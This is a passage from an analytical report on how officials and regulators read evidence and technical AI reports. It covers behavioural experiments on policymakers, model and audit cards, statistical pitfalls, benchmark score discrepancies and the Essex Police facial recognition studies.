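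The strength of the evidence did little to predict which ideas cities adopted. According to *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins's blog post on the study, cities adopted 25% of the ideas that had done worse than the existing approach, 25% of those that had done better by a margin that could be due to chance, and 30% of those with a statistically significant improvement. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third, but with about 24 trials in each third, the difference is between roughly four adoptions and nine, which could be luck. Evidence may therefore have some influence, but the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that it mostly determines what cities adopt.

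The best predictor of whether a city adopted a trial's findings was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. Suppose a city sends monthly notices to people with unpaid water bills, and a trial finds that a shorter notice works better. Somebody replaces the template, and the next batch uses the new wording. If the trial instead used a new postcard, somebody has to add the postcard to next year's work plan, and once the researchers leave, that may be nobody's job. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to *organisational inertia*, the tendency of organisations to keep doing what their routines already provide for.

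New postcards need printing and postage, but DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. This favours inertia over cost as the explanation, though the two are not entirely separate because staff time also costs money. The cities were also not assigned at random to new or existing messages, so departments that chose to rework an existing letter may have been more committed to it from the start.

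When asked to predict the findings, researchers and practitioners overestimated how much the evidence would affect adoption. The cities in the study had also shown some interest by agreeing to run the trials, which an agency that receives a critical report it never requested has not done.

### Neglect of uncertainty

A finding usually has to change an official's beliefs before it changes a decision. Hjort and colleagues tested this first step separately, with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors. Participants estimated how much a preschool programme would help children in their own town. The researchers then told them the location and size of a real study of such a programme and let them bid for its result with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. They bid tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. Most of those who saw a result moved their estimates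 towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

The officials gave larger studies more weight, but much less extra weight than the numbers justified. A study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under simple statistical assumptions, it should have had 10.9 times the weight relative to what the officials already believed, but they gave it 1.8 times the weight. The calculation does not show whether they trusted the large study too little or the small one too much.

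Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, call this tendency variance neglect. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were government officials, and the rest worked for aid agencies or did research. Each participant guessed how much a programme would raise school enrolment and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to show how sure they were. The researchers then showed them invented results that were randomly better or worse than their guess. Some participants also saw a *confidence interval*, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, which was randomly narrow or wide.

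The participants reacted too similarly to the same result whether its interval was narrow or wide, when they should have reacted much more strongly to the narrow one. This pattern was noisy and was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. The paper estimates that a typical participant who read six studies would end up with a range of plausible effects 2.2 points wide, when the evidence justified 3.2. The government officials were more certain of their initial guesses than the researchers were, and knew less about the programmes.

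A follow-up with 877 online workers helps to explain why. They could buy information of varying precision, and an ideal reasoner would have paid about eight times as much for the most precise as for the least. They paid only 1.3 times as much when the precision appeared as a confidence interval, and 1.8 times when it appeared as a sample size. They also paid extra for a 99% interval over a 95% interval that conveyed the same information, so many of them apparently did not understand what an interval meant. (How well people understand technical reports in general is a separate question.)

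The participants did adjust for uncertainty in a sensible direction, but probably by too little. In another part of the main study, 308 people divided a small sum of real money between cash transfers to families, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide intervals around the cash transfer results gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and gave 5.7 points more to research.

The tests of the invented station cameras showed a sixfold gap between groups. An official who neglects uncertainty will react to it in much the same way whether it comes from one day of data or four weeks.

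### Good news and bad news

Vivalt and Coville also found, in most versions of their analysis, that people changed their beliefs more when a result beat their expectations than when it fell short by the same amount. If this holds generally, a ministry that reads studies with mixed results will end up too optimistic. In their simulation of six studies, a typical participant estimated that the programme raised enrolment by 4.5 points, while an unbiased reader would have estimated 4.1. This error is small, and smaller than the effect of the same studies on people's certainty.

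Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias towards good news among the Brazilian officials and did not find it. Their estimate for the larger studies was imprecise, so they could have missed a moderate bias. Vivalt and Coville's sample included only about 84 government officials. It is therefore unclear whether officials favour good news, but both teams found that people give too little weight to differences in precision.

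### How much the size of an effect matters

Officials also have to judge whether an effect is large enough to act on. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal employees who work with evidence, most of them senior, for the highest price at which they would fund each of six invented programmes. The descriptions randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome or only a step towards it. Some versions did a thousand times as much good as others.

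The officials valued programmes more highly when they had more impact, but their valuations rose less than proportionally. The elasticity was 0.33, where 1 would mean that doubling the impact doubled the valuation. At 0.33, a programme with a thousand times the impact would be worth about ten times as much to them.

Two changes in presentation made the officials respond more to differences in impact. Showing them a stronger and a weaker version of the same programme on one screen raised the elasticity by 0.26, to about 0.59. At that elasticity, a thousandfold difference in impact would multiply the price by about 60. A calculator raised the elasticity by 0.20 by turning each possible price into an annual cost per person helped. It used only numbers already on the page, so the weak response without it came partly from the difficulty of the arithmetic, not entirely from the officials' preferences.

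These figures probably overstate the aids' effect somewhat. The paired programmes were identical except for their impact, which is seldom true of real options. Only 13% of the people invited took part, and no real budget depended on their answers.

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) found in *What policymakers want* that officials care more about the size of an effect than anything else, which seems at first to contradict Toma and Bell. In November 2025 they showed 1,713 US city and county employees pairs of invented programmes on housing, crime or staff burnout. A table listed 15 features of each programme, all varied at random, and participants said which programme, if either, they would recommend.

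| Change in the description | Rise in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | 3.2 |
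| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 (could be chance) |

The two findings are compatible. Spohn and colleagues put the programmes side by side, one of the aids that Toma and Bell found helpful. They also compared a large effect with no effect, a difference that is easier to see than the one between a large effect and a very large one.

The results at the bottom of the table should worry testing laboratories. Officials were hardly more likely to act on a result when told it came from a randomised experiment with 5,000 people than when told it came from a discussion group of 20. Participants also rated programmes with large effects as more reliably tested, although the researchers had assigned the test methods at random. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. Nakajima (2021) similarly found that US education officials preferred larger studies, and studies from places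 like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies.

Participants were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of in percentage points. Given the station cameras' false positive rates of 3% and 0.5%, a campaign group could correctly say that the minority's rate is 500% higher, and the vendor could correctly say that it is 2.5 points higher. The experiment suggests that the campaign group's version would have more influence.

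The sample is the main reason for caution. Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 people and 0.7% replied. Nearly three-quarters of respondents were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 2.5% held elected office. They were also imagining a job in a fictional city, and nobody would have blamed them for a bad choice.

### Numbers that contradict a political view

In most of these experiments the participants had little stake in the answer. Officials often do have one, and psychologists have long studied how that affects the way people read evidence. *Motivated reasoning* usually refers to reading new information with the aim of reaching a particular conclusion, rather than whichever one is correct. People who reason this way accept figures that suit them, look harder for faults in figures that don't, and sometimes misread a table.

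Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested this on elected politicians. They invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to take a survey in November 2014, and 954 answered. The councillors first said whether they preferred public or private providers for public services, an issue that divides Danish parties. They then read invented performance figures for two suppliers and had to say which had done better. This took some calculation, but only one answer was correct.

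Some councillors compared suppliers labelled A and B, while others compared a public supplier with a private one, so the correct answer could support or contradict their views. When the labels revealed the type of supplier, councillors tended to misread figures that contradicted their views. In a related experiment with 889 Danish councillors, one supplier had satisfied 83.0% of its users and the other 74.7%. The estimated chance of picking the correct supplier was 92% for councillors whose views best matched the figures and 57% for those whose views matched them least.

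In another experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues varied how much information councillors received, all of it pointing to the same supplier. Prior attitudes influenced the answers more when there was more evidence. A survey of 1,006 Danish citizens gave largely similar results. The researchers had expected more evidence to help, because earlier work had suggested a tipping point at which contrary information becomes too much to explain away.

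Evidence may still sway people with strong opinions. The councillors saw everything in one sitting, and the extra figures were of the same kind as the first ones. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, who were on the research team, still expect clear evidence to shift politicians' attitudes over a long period, because few can stay credible while denying it. Their experiment could not test that, but it does suggest that adding more tables to a report is a poor way to win over a hostile reader in the short term.

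The Brazilian mayors showed no such resistance, probably in large part because of the topic. Few politicians are strongly committed to opposing preschool programmes, whereas the Danish study used outsourcing because it was divisive. AI reports could cover either kind of topic. Many officials reading a test of police facial recognition would already have taken a position, while those reading a test of software that sorts hospital letters probably would not.

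### A regulator facing a company that resists

The findings about how people read numbers probably apply to regulators too, because they held for many kinds of reader. Toma and Bell found that federal officials responded weakly to impact and the general public even more weakly. Vivalt and Coville detected no significant differences in bias between officials, aid workers, researchers and online workers. Staff at a data protection authority might well be too impressed by a large disparity from a small test, and they would probably judge an error rate better if they also saw the rate for a comparable system.

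Inertia should carry over too, in two ways. First, a regulator that already inspects police databases every year can add a question about match thresholds to its form, whereas one with no inspections would have to find staff and a legal basis. Second, cameras that are already running will keep running unless someone decides to stop them, so a regulator has to overcome the police force's routines as well as its own.

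The 10-point effect in Brazil is a poor guide to how a regulator will respond to an audit. Mayors who sent the letters gained revenue and faced no opposition. A regulator that orders a company to change a product may face months of argument and perhaps lose in court. The regulator is also deciding whether to restrict somebody else, and a sound report may properly lead it to do nothing because the tool works well. An experiment that counts only adopted policies would record this as a failure.

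Sample size and test method also matter more when a regulator faces an opponent. The local officials in the 2025 experiment could ignore both without consequence, but a company's lawyers won't, because they have every reason to find the weakest part of the test. Knowing this, a regulator might check the methods before acting, which would correct the neglect that the experiments found. Or it might open a case because of one striking figure and discover the problem only when the company replies. None of the experiments included anyone whose job was to attack the evidence, so they don't show which is more common.

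Regulators also usually have to give reasons for their decisions, but this may not make them read evidence more carefully. In the related Danish experiment, some participants were told that they would have to justify their answers. Ordinary citizens then relied less on their prior attitudes, but councillors relied on them more, possibly because seeming inconsistent harms politicians. A regulator's staff do not stand for election, so they are more like the citizens in this respect. But an agency that has publicly accused a company has a position to defend, and may let that position influence how it interprets the next test of the company's product, as the councillors did with their tables.

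## How well do non-specialists understand technical reports?

The Danish councillors misread figures that contradicted their politics, but readers can also misread figures on which they have no opinion. One reason is that specialists mostly write technical documents for each other. A *model card*, for instance, is a short standard document in which a developer describes what a machine-learning model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed a model card to ten researchers and practitioners and asked how an analyst without their training would cope with it. One participant said it looked like the summary of an academic paper. A policy researcher expected lay readers to struggle with the terms "precision", "recall" and "accuracy". An AI ethics lead doubted that adding definitions would help much, because readers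 would still not know why a number mattered.

### A one-page card against a full report

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested readers directly instead of relying on experts' guesses about them. They designed a one-page card that describes an AI system. The top gives the system's purpose and its risk class under the European Union's AI Act. The middle lists benefits, risks, remedies for those risks, the data the system collects and the accuracy of its models. The bottom has contact details for complaints. They compared the card with a longer, conventional impact assessment report on the same topics.

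The 235 participants all lived in the US. They were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts (people in legal roles who probably review AI systems) and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the census by age, sex and race. Each read about two invented supermarket systems, one on a card and the other in a report. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and charged them, and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading about each system, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee to adopt or reject the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation running the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

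In each pair of figures below, the first is for the report and the second for the card.

| Group | Email quality (1 to 5) | Arguments per email | Average time | Usability (0 to 100) | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17, 3.53 | 2.61, 3.53 | 7 min 40 s, 6 min 5 s | 59, 67 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31, 3.59 | 2.95, 3.26 | 9 min 55 s, 7 min 24 s | 58, 69 | 58% |
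| Public | 1.91, 2.92 | 1.57, 2.34 | 6 min 34 s, 5 min 26 s | 49, 63 | 70% |

The format mattered more than the reader's background. Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails, on average, than compliance experts who had the report, although the two groups had slightly different tasks. Self-reported expertise made no detectable difference to people's scores.

Even so, 42% of the compliance experts preferred the report. One explained that its fuller account of impacts, risks and remedies allowed a thorough analysis. Others complained that the card left some material unexplained and gave too little guidance on complex points. This makes sense for people who may later have to defend their recommendations. The card also helped this group least in finding arguments, since they already found nearly three per email in the report. But in the ten minutes they had, they wrote much weaker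 emails with the report, even though some of them trusted it more.

The experiment measured understanding only indirectly, by scoring emails that participants wrote. To earn a 5, an email had to be specific, make a clear recommendation, and offer varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and remedies. These topics roughly match the card's headings, so a participant who took one line from each box would have done well. Nobody asked participants factual questions, such as what an accuracy figure meant or whether a test was too small to rely on. Both documents also came from the same honest source, whereas a regulator may get a card from a company that left out its worst result.

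The participants were online recruits, not regulators. They were paid about $12 an hour and spent less than ten minutes on each email. A supervisor who orders a company to change a product might work on the case for months, and would need the evidence behind every box on the card. Bogucka and colleagues do not see cards as a replacement for detailed reports when someone must prove compliance, and their card has a code that links to the full version. The result is probably most relevant to legislators' staff, who often have about ten minutes to read a report.

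### Length, tables and wording

Bogucka and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Bracamonte and colleagues gave non-experts longer and shorter versions of a model card. Readers found the longer versions harder to understand and interpret, but the short one made them trust the AI system slightly less. That lower trust may be appropriate if the system has real weaknesses and readers understood the card.

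Tables of results are another obstacle. A *confusion matrix* shows how often a system was right and wrong, and its cells usually have labels such as "true positive" and "false negative". Shen and colleagues, whom Bogucka and colleagues also cite, found that non-experts understood these tables significantly better when the labels described the actual situation and a flow chart showed which way to read. The invented station cameras would look like this:

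| | Camera flags the person | Camera lets the person pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people on the watchlist | 9 (correctly flagged) | 1 (missed) |
| 10,000 other people | 100 (flagged by mistake) | 9,900 (correctly ignored) |

Most of the people flagged are innocent, which is clear from the table but easy to miss in the rates of 90% and 1%.

People who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%", and better as absolute than as relative rates, according to research that Bogucka and colleagues summarise. The gap between groups at the station is easy to grasp as 30 false matches per 1,000 minority passers-by against 5 per 1,000 others. The denominators have to match, because anyone comparing "1 in 33" with "1 in 200" has to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk.

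Readers often interpret words for probability differently than the writer intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's reports conveyed, many chose figures well below 90%. They later found the same tendency in 24 countries. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range beside the word. If a developer writes that a model is "unlikely" to give useful help to someone building a weapon, one official may take that as 2% and another as 30% without realizing they disagree.

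Authors sometimes leave out ranges because they fear looking unsure. In 2020, Van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust, in a series of experiments that included one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure lowered people's trust in it only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. Testers therefore risk losing little trust by printing the range. It is less certain that officials use the range properly, since participants in Vivalt and Coville's experiments responded similarly to wide and narrow intervals.

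### Zero dangerous outcomes in 20 runs

Results of zero are especially easy to misread. Suppose testers put an AI agent through a dangerous scenario 20 times and see no harm. A minister's briefing might then describe the agent as safe. But an agent that causes harm in one run out of 20, on average, will often complete 20 runs without causing any.

If the true rate of harmful outcomes is *p*, the chance that one run has no harmful outcome is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 20 runs have none is (1 − *p*)²⁰.

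| True rate of harmful outcomes | Chance of seeing 20 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 14% | 5% |

Statisticians usually treat a rate as implausible if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁰, the chance of 20 clean runs at rate *p*, equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139. So 20 clean runs can rule out rates above roughly 14%, but not lower ones. The 14% is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero.

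Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer. It takes about 300 clean runs to bring the ceiling down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. Similarly, if each attempt to misuse the system has a 5% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The upper limit on the rate of harmful outcomes applies only to conditions like those of the test. If testers ran one scenario 20 times and the public will use the system in thousands of ways, the calculation gives little information about how often harm will occur in the other ways. The sentence "No harmful outcomes in 20 runs of one scenario, which is consistent with a rate of up to 14%" is clumsy, but an official who reads it is unlikely to conclude that the agent is safe.

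### One model, one test, several scores

A single score can also mislead, even on a well-known test. Developers and independent testers use MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, to compare AI models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered published results from many organisations, three of which had reported scores between 84.7% and 98.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The model fails about 77 problems at the lower score and five or six at the higher one. If a rival model scored 95%, an official could conclude that GPT-5 was better or worse, depending on which report they read.

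The gap is too large to be due to chance, because with 500 problems the margin of error around 84.7% is about three percentage points either way. The organisations must have either tested different things under the same name or tested the same thing in different ways.

A reader would first need to know which problems the model attempted. Results labelled "MATH" may come from MATH-500, from a larger collection or from a single subject such as algebra. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to one split of MATH-500 as run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that score is higher than the score for any of those three sources.

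Test settings can also affect scores. Testers usually cap the length of a model's answer, and a model that reasons at length may hit the cap before it reaches a result. If that happened on 71 of the 500 problems, a model that would otherwise score 98.9% would score 84.7%, even though its mathematical ability was the same. Testers may also have allowed the model different amounts of reasoning or worded the instructions differently. The marking may differ as well, since a strict program might reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2".

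A single pass through 500 problems, each marked right or wrong, can only produce scores that are multiples of 0.2%, so it could not produce 84.7% or 98.9%. The testers probably averaged several passes or used a different number of problems. Published results seldom include enough detail to settle such questions, and without it the scores are not a sound basis for ranking models.

### The cameras in Essex

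Police in Essex, a county east of London, have used vans with live facial recognition since August 2024. Their software comes from the Israeli company Corsight. British public bodies must by law consider whether their policies could discriminate, so the force wrote an equality assessment, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law. In May 2025, Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported the group's main criticism. The force had promised a match threshold of "0.6 or above" because false matches were equally common in all groups at that level, but that finding came from a government laboratory's test of NEC software, which the Metropolitan Police uses and Essex does not.

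Each product scores similarity on its own scale, so scores of 0.6 from two products are no more comparable than marks of 60 in two different exams. The critics were right about the document, although the vans apparently never ran at 0.6. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the deployments, gives the setting as 55 on a scale of 1 to 100 throughout and accepts that a threshold is specific to the software.

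The force had also misread a second source. It cited a "bias differential" of 0.0006 as the lowest among all the products tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Jennings shows that this number is the difference between the software's false match rates for Black women (0.0011) and white women (0.0005). The difference is small because both rates are small, but the rate for Black women is more than double the rate for white women. Computer Weekly found that in NIST's own comparison, which covers more groups, the worst group's rate was 113 times the best group's, and that at least 21 products did better.

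Those NIST figures are also for one-to-one checks, as at a passport gate, whereas a police van compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist. At a false match rate of 0.0011 per comparison, a list of 2,000 faces would produce about two false matches for every Black woman who walked past, if the software ran 2,000 separate comparisons. The vans have produced far fewer because they use a stricter threshold. The NIST figure was therefore a poor guide to both the fairness and the accuracy of the cameras.

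Essex Police began a long pause in its use of live facial recognition after a deployment on 26 August 2025. The pause became public only in March 2026, through an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, as Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported. The force's documents give different reasons for the pause. Jennings links it to three false alerts in nine days, but also lists it among the responses to a critical study by the University of Cambridge. The force's public explanation, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), mentions only the study.

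### Why the two Essex studies seemed to disagree

The force had commissioned two tests, and both came out in March 2026. For the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past the vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at a threshold of 55, the cameras recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, and recognised Black participants significantly more often than others. The National Physical Laboratory, which had also tested NEC's software, ran the other test. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the same threshold.

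| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Conditions | Live vans in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Recorded video from London and Cardiff, summer 2022 |
| Watchlisted people recognised | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Gap between Black and white participants | About 10 points | 3.2 points (90.8% and 87.6%) |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

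Researchers call a difference *statistically significant* if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, usually less than 5% of the time. A result that is not significant does not show that the groups are equal. The National Physical Laboratory's published standard errors imply that the true gap between Black and white participants in its test could be anywhere from one point in favour of white participants to about seven points in favour of Black participants. That range includes zero, but also gaps that a police force ought to care about.

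The gap was also likely to be smaller in the second test because the cameras missed so few people. Suppose that similarity scores form a bell curve, with most people near the middle, and that Black participants' scores are higher by a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). In the Cambridge test, the threshold was in the middle of the curve, where many people score close to it, so a shift of that size would raise recognition from 50% to 60%. In the second test, the threshold was near the lower edge, where few people score close to it, so the same shift would raise recognition from 88% to only 92%. The same difference in how the software scores people could therefore produce a gap of ten percentage points in one study and four in the other, and a test with 401 people could easily miss a four-point gap.

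Other differences between the tests may have mattered too. The recognition rate in the National Physical Laboratory's test ranged from 84% to 93% across filming days, and more of the Black participants came on the best day, which explains part of the gap it found. The largest gap in its data was between Black men (94.3%) and white men (86.5%), but picking the most extreme pair out of six groups after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the difference.

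Readers could also easily misunderstand the gap. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, quotes Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, as saying that wanted people are more likely to be caught by these cameras if they are Black. Calling the software "more accurate" for Black men makes this sound like good news for them. The article itself opens by saying that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people, which a reader could take to mean that innocent Black people were stopped more often, a different finding.

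The evidence on false matches is more limited. Essex Police state that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and that the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. At that proportion, four or more of the six would be Black by chance about 4% of the time. For three or more, the probability is about 17%, so the conclusion depends on a single person.

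The National Physical Laboratory recorded only seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, all involving three people, and acknowledged that this was too few to reveal a difference between groups. At 50 there were 21, and the difference was significant, with a rate of 2.67% for Black women and zero for white participants. These rates are for a watchlist of 180,000 faces, far longer than any that Essex uses. The laboratory judged the software not equitable at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. The official plain-language page, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists the thresholds that the testers considered (63, 55 and 50) and describes the differences at 63 and 55 as not significant, but omits what the testers found at 50.

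An ethics committee that advises public services in Essex sensibly told Essex Police not to ignore either study. It suggested bringing the two teams together to explain the difference between their findings (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). The force says it adopted the committee's recommendations, but its account does not mention a joint meeting.

The force did consult Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, who said that it could lower the threshold from 55 to 51 but would probably gain little. The change would add 1.7% to correct identifications and 0.23% to false alarms. On a quick reading, these percentages make the change look better than it is, because the 1.7% is a share of the wanted people who walk past and the 0.23% is a share of everybody else, a much larger group. The second figure also appears to assume the watchlist of 180,000 faces. For the force's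 usual list of about 2,000, it would shrink to roughly 1 in 39,000. The vans scan about 34,000 faces per deployment and have raised fewer than five correct alerts each time. On these figures, the lower threshold would add nearly one false alarm per deployment and one correct alert every eleven or so deployments. The vans have so far made fewer false matches than the laboratory's rates predict, so the change might add fewer false alarms than this, but the counts still support Taylor's advice much more clearly than the percentages do.

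Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the cameras had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a true false-match rate of up to about 1 in 118,000, a much stronger result than zero in 20 runs. The rate still depends on the photographs used. The laboratory used standard custody-style pictures and saw no false alerts scoring above 61, but one of the false alerts in August 2025, from a side-on picture of a missing child, scored 75.46.

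The new figures cannot settle the argument between the two studies, which was mainly about wanted people whom the cameras miss. Counting those people requires knowing who walked past, which researchers know in a staged test but nobody knows on an ordinary street. The force found no disparity between groups when it checked its past alerts and arrests, but those records cover only people the software had already picked out.

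## Do AI reports contain what officials need to judge them?

Outsiders could work out why the two Essex studies reached different results because both teams had published their match threshold, number of participants and filming conditions. Reports on general-purpose AI models often leave out comparable details. An official may understand such a report and still not know whether to believe it, whether it is relevant to their decision, or whether it is out of date.

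### What goes into an audit card

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists what readers need to know about a test besides its result. The researchers reviewed 25 earlier papers on evaluation, auditing and transparency, then refined the list through interviews. The result is a checklist called an audit card, which auditors can publish separately or build into a system card.

Three principles apply to the whole report. Auditors should *justify* their choices, such as picking one benchmark over another. They should state their *assumptions*, such as how a test score relates to behaviour in real use. They should also acknowledge *limitations* on what their evidence can support. The rest of the card covers six features of the particular audit.

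To see how current practice compared, the researchers scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025 on leading AI models. These included developers' papers and system cards, and reports by the British and American government institutes and the non-profit evaluator METR. Each report scored 2 for covering a feature comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

| Feature | What the auditors should report | Average score (0 to 2) | What readers cannot judge without it |
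|---|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Expertise and background | 0.75 | Credibility |
| What they tested | Version, scope, purpose, plans to repeat the test, when the findings expire | 1.25 | Relevance, timeliness |
| How they tested it | Set-up, why the test measures the risk, how to read the scores | 1.15 | Credibility, relevance |
| Access and resources | Access to the system, with or without its safeguards; time, money and computing power | 0.35 | Credibility |
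| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid; conflicts of interest | 0.15 | Credibility, legitimacy |
| Review and communication | Outside review, a way to send corrections, a summary, definitions | 1.10 | Credibility |

Of the three principles, reports scored highest on limitations, with an average of 1.30, followed by justifications at 1.10 and assumptions at 0.56. Most reports discussed limitations in general terms without connecting them to particular choices of method. Four Google DeepMind documents had averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across all nine items, so the company could evidently report more than it sometimes did.

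The scale is coarse, and the researchers chose the 20 reports for their focus on leading models, so the averages give a rough picture of practice up to early 2025. They can also hide gaps, because the reports scored highest of the six features on describing what they had tested, yet none of the 20 stated when its findings would expire.

### Who did the testing, and under what conditions

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about the auditors' access and resources, and none did so comprehensively. These omissions matter most when testers find nothing wrong. For example, testers might report that a model gave little useful help to someone trying to build a weapon. If they had three days and the model's safety filters were on, the result is weak evidence of what a determined person could get in three months after bypassing the filters. To judge how reassuring such a result is,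 officials need to know how long the testers had and what they could switch off.

Three reports gave some account of how the auditors were selected, their contracts or their conflicts of interest. Even these mostly described the contracts of people hired to provide a human score for comparison, and said little about the core auditing team. The omission matters because, as Brundage and colleagues note, outside testers depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Such testers may hesitate to publish a harsh finding. The joint reports by the British and American institutes scored above average overall, but zero on disclosing this information about auditors.

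Three of the experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that people currently judge testers informally, by their reputation and past work. That may be enough for specialists who know the testers, but a legislator's assistant doesn't have that knowledge.

The researchers examined 21 laws, official frameworks and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosures about integrity, and only two did so for access and resources. The March 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was among the most thorough. It appeared to require checks for conflicts of interest among external auditors, but did not require companies to describe those checks in the report they submit to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission published the final code in July 2025.

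### Results that nobody can rerun

Other omissions make scores harder to reproduce. For the Evaluation Cards project, Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 AI models and checked what information came with each one. The results covered 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test.

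For most tests, the researchers looked for only two settings, the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the cap on answer length. The cap was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. A low cap alone could account for a gap as large as the one between GPT-5's published scores on MATH-500. Tests of AI agents also needed an evaluation plan and a statement of its limits, and none of those entries had either.

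Developers documented their tests less fully than outside organisations did. In 180 cases where both had published a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers reported none of the basic settings, while the outside organisations reported 16.6% of them on average.

Comparing a score with another organisation's result can partly substitute for rerunning the test. But for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model, but a reader who sees only the name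 and the scores can't tell.

"One party" often means an outside tester or a public leaderboard, so the 98.2% does not show that developers mostly evaluate their own models. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Because the data come from leaderboards and a community collection, a setting that a developer explained in a paper's appendix may count as missing.

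Few officials would rerun a benchmark themselves, but a regulator's technical unit might, and so might an expert hired by a company that disputes the result. A score that both sides can reproduce is harder to dismiss. If a report omits the settings needed to rerun the benchmark, a regulator with the power to demand information can ask the company for them, but a legislator's staff usually have only what is public.

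### A plain-language version for policy readers

Adding settings to a report would not by itself help a reader who doesn't know what they mean. Staufer and colleagues conclude that auditors currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. Testers write for a technical audience, and policymakers often read the reports only at a high level because they have little time or technical knowledge. The evidence about policymakers is thin. The study attributes it to two of its eight on-the-record interviewees, a policy researcher and someone who worked in operations at a testing organisation, so neither was describing their own habits as a policymaker.

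Evaluation Cards came closer to the intended readers. It is based on interviews with 12 people between February and April 2026 (the abstract gives the number as ten). Two ran evaluations at a North American government agency without regulatory powers, and one led an evaluation team at a European government agency. Another was a policy assistant to "a member of the European Union", presumably of its Parliament. The policy interviewees wanted clear conclusions, and all of them wanted to know who had reported a result.

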